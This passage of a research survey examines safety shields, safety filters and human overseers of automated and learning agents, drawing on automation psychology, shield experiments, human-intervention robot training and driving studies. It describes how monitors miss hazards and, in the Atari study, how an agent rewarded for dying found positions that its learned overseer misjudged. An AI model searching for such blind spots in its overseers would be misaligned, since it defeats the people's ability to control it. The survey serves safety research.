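The same chapter warns against relying on people to watch. During long periods of inactivity they become bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. Even if an alarm woke the controllers, they could not decide well without knowing the current traffic and the traffic shortly before. The report therefore urges "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines break down. It also cites an experiment in which pilots, blindfolded and disoriented in the air,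 had to level the aircraft when they could see again. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when looking at the instruments, and 1.35 seconds when looking at the ground. These pilots knew that something was wrong and were waiting to act. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second travels about 46 metres in 1.55 seconds.

The psychologists preferred to have machines monitor people. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible for a pilot or controller to break a basic safety rule, for example by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They pointed to the railways, which had long relied on people to move traffic and mainly on automatic machines to prevent collisions. In today's terms, this arrangement is a shield with a human as the agent.

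The report also discusses another hope, that human operators would provide graceful degradation by keeping a system partly working when automatic equipment would fail completely. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely under the load in disasters, and informed opinion held that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. The psychologists called any general rule of this kind "highly problematical", and proposed testing it against records from wartime, floods and partial power failures. A switchboard operator in a flood has plenty to do and does not have to detect the emergency, which is obvious. A person who is poor at monitoring may therefore still be valuable once everybody knows that something has gone wrong.

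### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explains how automation can weaken the person it relies on. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. This usually included watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concludes that automatic alarms are needed to monitor for faults. This is sensible for a known fault such as high pressure, but a hazard like the glass wall sets off no alarm. The half-hour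 limit may matter less for a crane in plain view than for a slowly drifting gauge, but without an alarm, the person still has to be looking to notice either one.

Operators who do notice a fault may lack the context to deal with it. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency gets no such preparation. Manual skill also fades without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but one who has only been watching may overshoot, overcorrect and set the process swinging. The operator then struggles to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections, which is one way a justified takeover turns into a false override.

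Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If one of a drone's motors is failing, the controller may speed up the others, so the drone flies level and looks healthy from the ground until the remaining motors reach their limit. Bainbridge notes that Fitts-style lists count graceful degradation as a human advantage over machines, but argues against copying it in computers because a gradual failure is harder to notice. Bainbridge says automatic systems "should fail obviously". Designers do not always have to choose between compensating for a fault and making it obvious, since the drone can do the first and immediately report that it is doing so, provided its software recognises the fault.

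Bainbridge also argues that when a failure runs its course within seconds, a person cannot take over in time, so the response has to be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, engineers should not build the process. But people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. This favours a vehicle that can stop safely and wait for advice over one that hands control to a person at speed.

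Rasmussen's three levels of performance help explain why time matters so much. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly without conscious control. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, like a recipe, once the person recognises the situation it belongs to. When no rule fits, the person has to use knowledge-based behaviour, which means forming an explicit goal, thinking of possible plans, and testing them by trial and error or in a mental model of how the system works.

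Switching to this slower kind of reasoning is hard, partly because people keep looking for a rule. Another Three Mile Island operator, Faust, told Congress that the crew were still trying to work out which procedure applied, when nobody had written one for what was happening. Operators normally use a gauge reading to choose a procedure. When no procedure fits, the reading is of little use unless they can work out what it means physically. That takes time, and the display may not show the information they need.

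A hazard can be missing from the shield's model and still be familiar to the person. The firefighter's crossed arms are one example. Another is a child running into the road, for whom an experienced driver brakes almost by reflex. People have the best chance against hazards that the engineers forgot or could not formalise but that everyone learns to handle in ordinary life. Their chances are much worse when the situation is new to them too, as it was at Three Mile Island.

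Cummings adds expertise as a level above knowledge. People gain it only by using their knowledge in very different and uncertain conditions. On this view, a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a system failure is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. Cummings illustrates knowledge-based behaviour with the airliner that lost both engines over New York in 2009. The captain judged that ditching in the Hudson River was better than trying for an airport, while the flight computer calculated the ideal gliding speed and adjusted the aircraft's pitch. This was graceful degradation, since the captain and the computer together limited the harm after the engines had failed.

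### The dispute over the lists

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer cannot hand one task to a machine and expect the person to do the rest as before. They therefore reject dividing work by a Fitts list, which sets out what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (the MABA-MABA of the title). A designer using such a list for a shielded system might assign calculation to the machine and judgement to the person. Dekker and Woods would ask instead how to make people and automation get along together.

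*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) applies this criticism to cars that steer and control their speed while a driver supervises. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone on a team of two who has no instructions, may have to finish the job immediately and without notice if the other member cannot go on, and is at fault if the team fails. They call this "leftover allocation", because the person gets whatever the engineers could not automate. With a shield, the leftovers include every hazard that nobody thought of, so it is hard to train the driver for them.

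De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, argue that the list is a good approximation and that its critics have often overlooked the report around it. Decades before computers became common, that report described fading skills and the difficulty of taking over. They also object that theories of teamwork between people and machines do not tell an engineer whether to automate a particular task. They note, however, that Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) is more critical of the wider approach. It describes Fitts's main remedies as training, design and automation, and one aim as making people perform as reliably as the machines to which engineers compared them.

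The criticism by Dekker and Woods implies that the percentages in the chain depend on the shield as well as the person. A better shield makes missed hazards rarer, which gives the person less practice and less reason to keep watching. In the original example, the shield misses 100 hazards and the person prevents 25 of the accidents, so 75 happen. Suppose a new shield misses only 50 hazards, but the person catches 10% of them instead of 25%. Accidents fall to 45, so the new shield is clearly worth having. If the new shield misses 90 hazards and the person's rate also falls to 10%, 81 accidents happen, six more than with the old shield.

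## Experiments with shields whose models are wrong

The better a shield works when its model is wrong, the fewer hazards are left for a human to catch. Several research groups have tested this in simulation and with robot arms, usually by changing the environment after building the shield or by giving the shield an incomplete model. Most also propose a remedy, which typically helps with one or two kinds of hazard outside the model.

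### One tile too far

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) reports the simplest test. A simulated robot has to cross a frozen lake of 10 by 10 tiles, 16 of which are holes. The shield blocks any move that its model predicts will end in a hole. For the first 350 attempts, each move takes the robot one tile, as the model predicts, and the shielded robot never falls in. The researchers then make the ice slippery, so that each move takes the robot two tiles instead of one. If there is a hole two tiles ahead, the model predicts that the robot will stop safely in front of it, so the shield permits the move and the robot slides in.

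The shield's model is a small neural network that retrains on new observations, so most falls come soon after the ice changes. Over 50 trials, the probability of reaching an unsafe state was 0.0156% with the shield and 0.772% without it. The shield did so much better partly because its model was right for most of each trial, which included normal ice before and after the slippery period.

The remedy is a safety margin that grows with the model's latest error. If the robot stops one tile from where the model predicted, the shield also forbids every tile within one tile of a hole. The robot can then overshoot by one tile without landing in a hole. The margin reduced the probability to 0.00179%, and in 60% of the trials the robot never reached an unsafe state.

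The margin can't help with the first slip, because there is no error to measure until the robot slips. The margin also blocked the route the robot had learned, so the robot took longer to find a new one. In two trials, the robot did not recover when the ice returned to normal. It kept reaching unsafe states, so it never gathered the data its model needed.

The Fear Field covers only unmodelled dynamics. The shield's map included every hole, and a hole missing from it would have caused no prediction error before the robot fell in.

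### Ranges instead of single numbers

If a probability is uncertain, a shield can use a range of values instead of a single one. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate such ranges from observed outcomes and build a robust shield, which keeps the risk under the limit even if the true values are the worst in the ranges.

Suppose the drone that has to fly ten steps beside a wall, with a total risk limit of 5%, has already flown 100 such steps without drifting. A shield that treated the observed frequency as the true risk would put the risk at zero and approve the flight. The formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of 3.6% per step on the true chance of a drift, or 31% over ten steps, so a robust shield rejects the flight. After 1,000 steps without a drift, the upper limits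 are 0.37% per step and 3.6% over ten steps, and the robust shield approves. If the true chance were 2% per step, the drone would almost never fly 1,000 steps without drifting.

The shield also has a budget for total risk. In the earlier example of four steps, each with an optional gamble that has a 10% chance of disaster, an agent with a 10% budget can gamble once. If it survives, its budget is used up and it must choose the harmless action from then on.

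The researchers tested the method on two versions each of three simulated tasks: media streaming, a grid with coloured bombs, and Pacman. They gave the shields between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small to moderate samples, shields that treated observed frequencies as exact often failed to meet the safety requirement, though they frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement at every sample size where the researchers could build them. In one Pacman task, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety check used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than these runs.

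The proof depends on knowing which outcomes are possible. However many samples the researchers collect, an outcome that never appears could still be possible. They therefore either give the shield a list of possible outcomes or assume that every possible outcome has a minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 370 identical results in a row from one action are enough to rule out any other result at 95% confidence. A danger with a probability below 1% could go undetected.

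Robust shields therefore protect against wrong probabilities, which are a mild form of unmodelled dynamics. They don't help with objects or rules missing from the list of states, or with a sensor that reports the wrong state. The samples also came from a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

### Relearning during use

A real machine may have to collect its samples while it works. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with a shield that has no data and, by default, rebuild it after every 1,000 episodes. Their standard version assumes the worst values in its estimated ranges. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of ignoring the shield and choosing a random action. Without these random actions, the agent tends to stop exploring once the shield has found one acceptable route. Some of the data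 that improve the shield therefore come from actions it would have blocked.

Brorholt and colleagues ran each version 100 times on each of five simulated tasks. During learning, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations in most tasks as a shield given the true probabilities. In a task with checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy of an unshielded agent was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% with the adaptive shield and 4.5% with the shield given the true probabilities.

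The result was worse in an aircraft task, where the agent has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The final policy under the standard adaptive shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit for each decision was 5%. Robust estimates were not always safer here. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds a mediocre route early and flies it often, which narrows the estimated range of that route's risk. Other routes keep wide ranges because the agent has hardly tried them, so the shield keeps the agent on the mediocre route.

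For example, suppose the familiar route has a true risk of 8%, and thousands of flights have narrowed the estimate to between 7% and 9%. Another route has a true risk of 3%, but the agent has flown it only ten times, without an accident, so its risk could be anywhere from 0 to 31% based on the data. A shield that compares worst cases compares 9% with 31% and requires the familiar route, so its caution about the unfamiliar route keeps the agent on the more dangerous one. An optimistic shield compares 7% with 0, lets the agent try the other route and soon gets better data.

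No single interval between shield updates suited every task. When the researchers updated the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the unsafe share rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task but fell from 8.2% to zero in the gravity task. A shield could also fail if it didn't calculate far enough ahead. In one task, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. Shields that calculated up to 75 steps ahead let it take the more rewarding road, which was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. When the shield calculated 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe.

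Like robust shields, this method corrects wrong probabilities. It assumes that the world does not change and that the designers know every possible transition, so it would not cover even the extra tile on the frozen lake.

Relearning does not correct wrong safety rules either. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a program to estimate the risk of a whole manoeuvre, such as travelling to the next junction of a simulated town. On one map, the simulator makes the agent repeat its previous move 30% of the time, and a shield that checks only the next step would miss this inertia. On a larger map without inertia, the method reduced safety violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that chose among the same manoeuvres. The program learns from safety scores that hand-written rules give to each step, and the experiment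 assumes correct rules and noise-free sensors. If the rules omitted a danger, the program would learn to rate driving into it as safe.

### When the machine does not know where it is

Some shields allow for poor sensing by permitting an action only if it is safe in every state the machine might be in. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) gives the example of a maze in which the agent can tell only whether its cell is ordinary, a trap or the exit. A move may take the agent one cell or two. The shield's model must include both outcomes, but it does not need their probabilities.

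Suppose the designers left out the two-cell slip. The agent is in cell 3 of a corridor, there is a trap in cell 6, and the agent moves right. According to the model it is now in cell 4, but it has slipped to cell 5. All ordinary cells look alike, so the observation fits the model. The shield permits another move to the right because the model predicts that the agent will reach cell 5, and the agent enters the trap. A shield that allowed for slips would have listed cells 4 and 5 as possible positions and blocked the second move. In this case, one wrong transition makes every later estimate of the agent's position unreliable, even if the agent never slips again.

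Carr and colleagues warn that a shielded agent may violate its safety rules if the partial model has a different structure from the real system. They present this as a condition of the method and give no failure rate. To speed up computation, they divide a large model into parts and compute a shield for each. This cut the computing time for a 16-by-16-cell maze from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For a 20-by-20 maze, computing a single shield timed out, while computing the divided one took 1,605 seconds. Faster computation gives designers less reason to leave things out of a model, but it does not help them notice what they have forgotten to include.

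These shields can handle a sensor that is vague or noisy in ways the model describes, but not one that fails in other ways. They also need someone to list the relevant objects and rules.

### Filters that learn from video

The physics of an open bag of sweets is hard to write down, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on camera images from a robot arm in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. People labelled the images that showed a spill. A safety filter then works backwards, as a shield does on a grid, to find latent states from which the arm can no longer avoid a spill. The filter replaces any action that would take the arm too close to such a state.

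The training data consisted of 1,300 recordings with an open bag of red Skittles, including 150 in which a person lifted the bag and spilled some. The researchers tested the filter on a control policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. They had trained this policy with the bag sealed, so that nothing fell out. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it spilled only one.

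The researchers then replayed one recorded motion known to cause a spill, using bags the model had never seen. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a red bag on a black cloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's. With the Classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the sweets fell but could not prevent the spill. M&M's bags are stiffer and more papery, and the researchers suggest that the image software recognised the likeness between the bags but the world model had not learned how a stiffer bag moves.

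The paper notes that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict. For example, it can't prevent spills unless its training data included them. Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulation where the training data contained no right turns, the filter classed positions as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

A learned filter can thus cover objects and properties that engineers would struggle to describe, if the recordings include them. It still works after some changes in appearance, but it can fail when the dynamics are new. It has no separate protection against a faulty camera, and the recordings don't include a rule that someone has just improvised.

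### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

At the edge of its training data, a learned model may make predictions that are badly wrong but look normal. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives towards a forbidden area missing from the training data. In the model's predicted images, the car enters the area and then jumps to a safe place, so a filter that relied on this prediction would let the car continue.

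Their remedy is to train several small networks, five in the robot tasks, to predict the next latent state. The networks start from different random settings but learn from the same data, so they tend to agree about familiar actions and differ about unfamiliar ones. The measure of uncertainty is:

disagreement = spread of the pooled predictions − average spread of the individual predictions

If all five networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the outcome is noisy but familiar, and the disagreement is zero because the two terms are equal. If each network confidently predicts something different, the pooled spread is much larger and the score is high. The filter treats a score above a threshold as a failure, like a fallen block, and steers away from states that lead to either.

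The researchers set the threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction, using recordings held out of training. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but it does not guarantee that an unfamiliar danger will score above the threshold. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

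A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The filters learned from 3,000 recordings that covered only some of the ways a stack can fall. The results below are from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
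| World model and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| World model and total uncertainty, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Counting disagreement as danger cut failures by a third but made the filter replace about five times as many actions. Counting ordinary noise as well reduced failures only slightly further and left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

The method also worked on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. The researchers trained the arm's model on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. When they replayed 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse, the tower fell less often with the filter that used the uncertainty measure than with the filter that didn't.

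In another part of the Jenga experiment, a person moved the arm by remote control, and the filter overrode the person's erratic or unfamiliar commands instead of stopping to ask for help. This is useful if the person is clumsy, but if the person has noticed a hazard that the model lacks, such as a child's hand behind the tower, the filter may override the command that would avoid it because that command is unfamiliar.

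Seo and colleagues say that a deployed system would also need a monitor that detects when the whole system's confidence is low, and that their uncertainty measure might serve for this. Such a monitor could stop the robot and call a person. Its value would depend on how often it raised false alarms and whether the robot could stop and wait safely.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to covering new objects and new dynamics, because nobody has to name them in advance. But like a model monitor, it can respond only to hazards that change the sensor data, and clean glass or a false reading that looks normal may not change it. The firefighter's crossed arms might look unfamiliar enough to keep the drone away, but a harmless sight, such as a person putting up an umbrella, might also keep it away. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur during operation,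 and note that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

### Surprises that the experimenter chose

In simulation, researchers can repeat the same unexpected event thousands of times without risk and find out why a shield failed. Brorholt and colleagues wrote the true probabilities themselves, so they could calculate how dangerous each final policy was. Comparisons between two filters tested under the same mismatch are therefore fairly trustworthy.

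The failure rates do not apply to real use, because they depend on how often the experimenter introduces conditions that the shield's model does not cover. On the frozen lake, another 350 attempts before the ice changed would have lowered the shielded robot's failure rate without improving the shield. Experimenters also tend to test a remedy on the problem it was designed for. The Fear Field adds a margin equal to the distance by which the robot misses its predicted tile, and the test made the robot miss by one tile.

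Laboratory hardware adds physics that nobody programmed. Nakamura and colleagues chose the M&M's bags, but they did not have to specify how the bags would bend or when the sweets would fall. Their test comes closer to a real surprise than an extra tile does, although the researchers knew which object was new and were watching for a spill. Improvised rules are harder to test, because an experimenter who puts the firefighter's gesture into a simulator has to decide its meaning beforehand. None of these experiments measured whether a person could catch the hazards that a filter missed. In the robot-arm tests that involved people, they operated the arm and the filter corrected them.

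## Experiments with people overseeing a learning agent

Several groups have put a person in charge of stopping an agent while it learns, which is when it makes the most mistakes. Most wanted the agent to learn faster and measured its progress more carefully than the person's ability to catch hazards.

### Four hours of Atari

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and two colleagues, working at Oxford and Stanford, tried to train an agent on three Atari video games without letting it cause a single catastrophe. Nothing in an Atari game does real harm, so they chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

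Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For each game, a person watched every frame at reduced speed for about four and a half hours. If the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the overseer blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The software stored each frame and action, labeled as blocked or allowed. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set it to block an action even if the risk of catastrophe seemed small, because a needless block does less harm than a missed catastrophe. The Blocker then oversaw the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, serving as a shield without a formal model or a proof.

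In Pong, the agent mastered the game with no catastrophes. The same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The agent in Space Invaders also played well and caused no catastrophes, but the researchers had to help the overseer collect examples. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some rounds with the agent in the centre or on the right. They could do this only because they already knew where the other barriers were.

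Preventing deaths was harder in Road Runner, where agents tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, which offers easier points than the second. The first Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. The agent then found a new way to die, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. An agent that explores at random and earns points for dying is effectively searching for situations the Blocker misjudges.

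The researchers then checked this Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. So the overseers had made mistakes even though the game was slowed down and they had chosen the rule themselves. The paper does not report how many of these mistakes were missed dangers and how many were needless blocks.

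When the agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe but nobody blocked it, it never stopped causing them. The Pong results point to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids a danger stops seeing examples of it, forgets to avoid it and tries it again. Even after mastering Pong, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both its learning and its random choices. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs an overseer, human or automatic, for as long as it learns.

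### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations. The Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, which comes to about 16,000 seconds of watching, or a little over four hours. Training the Blocker would take longer if the agent were safer to begin with. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching.

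Hazards that appear late in a task also increase the time people must spend overseeing the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year.

A short conference version by Saunders and colleagues (2018) leaves out Road Runner and reports how much human labour Space Invaders took. The overseer labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours, and the paper estimates that watching all 5 million training frames would have taken 125 hours. At the overseer's rate it would have taken 500 hours, unless the two totals count frames differently, but the Blocker saved most of the work by either estimate.

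Saunders and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, calling the person only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. They add that the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. It would have to detect possible hazards that nobody has shown it, which is much of the person's job.

### Robots that learn from corrections

Researchers now use human intervention to train real robots. Typically, an operator watches a robot arm attempt a task, takes over with a hand controller when something goes wrong, and then gives control back. The learning program trains on both the operator's corrections and the robot's own attempts.

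Human intervention during training can work very well. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms on eight tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and hanging a decorative knot on a hook. Their method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time a leading earlier method needed. After an hour of training, the robot hung the knot every time without help.

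Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, noticed that a robot's failures often cluster in a few starting positions. They had the operator return to those positions and added a program that chose among the robot's possible actions. The robot's final success rate on three real tasks was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than with a standard method. The robot and operator together completed 98% of 1,009 training episodes, but that figure includes episodes in which the robot needed no help, so it does not measure how often the operator caught mistakes. The failures included mistakes the operator could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

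The usual measures also don't count the hazards that the operator missed. Zhao and colleagues report the robot's success rate without help, the share of steps under human control, and the length of each attempt. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses similar measures. *UniIntervene++* (2026) keeps human override as an external safety layer, but its main measures are also success and the share of steps under human control. A low share of steps under human control could mean that the robot made few mistakes or that the operator missed them.

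### Late, mistaken and missed interventions

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person oversaw a simulated car with their hands on a steering wheel. The car had about 30 collisions in 50 minutes of training, compared with about 2,768 for an unsupervised agent that learned to drive about as well.

Much of that difference arises because the supervised car trained for 30,000 steps and the unsupervised one for a million. Per thousand steps, the supervised car had 1.0 collisions and the unsupervised one 2.8. The unsupervised figure includes a long period after the agent had learned the basics, so the person probably gave more protection early on than these averages suggest. Still, the person did not prevent every collision, despite being ready to take over and doing so for more than a quarter of the steps.

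Some of the remaining collisions may have been impossible to prevent, but people also intervene late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that experts overseeing a simulated car sometimes did not react in time, waited to see whether the car would recover from a developing mistake, or took over too late to prevent a crash. The researchers had asked the experts to tolerate larger errors as training went on, but report that delays also arose naturally. The experts graded their own delays on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or could not be prevented. The paper does not say how many delays received each grade, so it provides no rate of late interventions.

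The agent also learns less from late interventions. If the expert takes over just before a car hits a tree, the agent learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid, using a program as the expert. With equal amounts of training data, the agent earned an average reward of 4,165 when the interventions came promptly and 3,343 when they came late.

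Mistaken interventions are common too. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people familiar with remote control to oversee a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers scored each intervention with a program that had learned to do the tasks well. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in. The person's action scored better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. These scores measure progress, not safety, so backing the arm away from a hazard unknown to the program would also score badly. The corrections were still useful for training. In tests on real robots, a method that treated them as hints instead of perfect examples raised success rates by 10 to 50 percentage points.

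Switching control from the robot to a human operator can itself cause problems. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, cites research in which the robot's hand jumped when the operator took over because the robot's position did not match that of the operator's controls.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people usually stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed. Overseers who wait for this sign could miss some hazards outside a shield's model. For example, a drone flying toward a clean pane of glass keeps making progress until it hits the glass. However, the participants' job was to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the experiment does not show how they would react to a danger that left progress unaffected.

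*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, although its robot was not learning. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In three scenarios the robot got stuck, and human intervention generally helped. In the fourth it kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake.

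This detection rate is imperfect because each participant could intervene only once per scenario, which ended the simulation. The wrong turn came near the end, so anyone who had intervened earlier never saw it. The mistake also wasted time without endangering anyone. Across the four scenarios, novices' interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot explored, and some reduced it. Yet the novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experts' 6.8.

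### Enforcing a rule and discovering a hazard

Saunders and colleagues made their catastrophes easy to catch. The overseers chose the catastrophes, so they did not have to work out what was dangerous. Slowing the game gave them time to react, and a simple change of action could avert each catastrophe at the last moment. The experiment therefore tested whether two people could enforce their own rules for a few hours. In Pong, a programmer could have enforced the rule by comparing the paddle's height with a fixed limit.

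The method itself lets an overseer block anything that seems unacceptable, without a rule set in advance, and the Blocker can learn from those decisions. In principle, a person could discover a hazard and teach the Blocker to recognize it, but only if the hazard occurs while the person is watching. A hazard that arises once in 100 hours on average has about a 4% chance of appearing in four and a half hours, and a single example would probably not be enough to train a Blocker.

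Operators of learning robots also enforce known rules. They know what a successful attempt looks like, and sometimes they have instructions about when to step in. Zhao and colleagues wrote a standard procedure for when to intervene because intervening at every small mistake made the robot rely too much on help. Letting a robot make small mistakes makes sense when teaching it, but an operator who follows such a procedure may wait longer to respond to something strange.

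A person can also enforce a known rule using information that the machine lacks. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), a robot pushes a plug into a socket. The operator can see when the plug is only partly in, which the robot's base camera may not show. The operator already knew that the plug had to go all the way in, so they did not discover a new kind of hazard.

Software can often enforce a rule if engineers can state it precisely. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) combines an operator, who can take over an assembly robot at any time, with a provably safe layer that limits contact force. The operator does not have to judge how hard the robot is pressing and can pay more attention to everything else. Testing whether operators then notice hazards that nobody has mentioned would need a different experiment.

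### How to test discovery

Suppose a robot arm is stacking boxes, with a shield that prevents collisions. After an hour, a box arrives with liquid dripping from one corner, and the arm is about to place it above a power socket. The shield's model has no feature for leaks. To test whether people discover such a hazard themselves, experimenters would tell participants what the robot is for and how to stop it, but would not mention leaks or list dangers. The experimenter running the session should not know when the leaking box will arrive, so that they cannot give it away. Harmless coloured water and a dead socket would make the test safe.

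A second group would do the same job after a warning about leaking boxes. If 90% of the warned participants stopped the arm in time but only 50% of the others did, the 40-percentage-point gap would measure how much harder it is to discover a hazard than to enforce a rule. If the warned group also did badly, the problem might be the view, the controls or the time available.

The researchers would need to record when the leak became visible, the last moment when stopping the arm would help, and what the participant did, so that they could distinguish a missed hazard from a late or mistaken response. They would also need to know what the robot would have done without the person. Jiang and colleagues did something similar by continuing their simulation after each intervention and comparing the result with the robot working alone. The sessions should also include harmless oddities, such as a box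 with wet-looking varnish, to show how often people stop the robot unnecessarily.

Some recent studies already use parts of this design. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) first ran a walking robot without supervision to find where it failed, then asked participants to supervise it without a prescribed strategy while also checking its labels for objects. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) had 60 people supervise 64 pick-and-place actions, and varied how well the robot had performed before. A discovery study should vary this too, because people may watch a robot less closely after it has done well. It should also include long uneventful periods, because supervision demands constant vigilance, which causes fatigue, as *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

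The main expense would be recruiting people. After one surprise, participants will look for others, so each person can provide only one valid test. If the true detection rate is 50%, the margin of error would be about 35 percentage points with eight participants and about 10 with 100. Comparing warned and unwarned groups would require 100 people in each. Each additional kind of hazard would require new participants.

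## Experiments with drivers whose automation misses a hazard

Driving experiments have come closer to testing whether people discover such hazards. In these experiments, a car steers and controls its own speed while a person at the wheel supervises (Level 2 automation). The researchers make the automation miss a hazard and give no warning, so only the driver can prevent a crash. These cars have no formal shield, but an object the automation fails to represent is dangerous for the same reason as one missing from a shield's model.

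Drivers can fail this test because they do not see the hazard, see it but do not realize that the car will not deal with it, or act too late. The remedy depends on the cause. A reminder to watch the road, for example, does little for a driver who is already looking at the hazard.

### A bag in the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The crash results come from 76 drivers in two of these experiments, which *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation.

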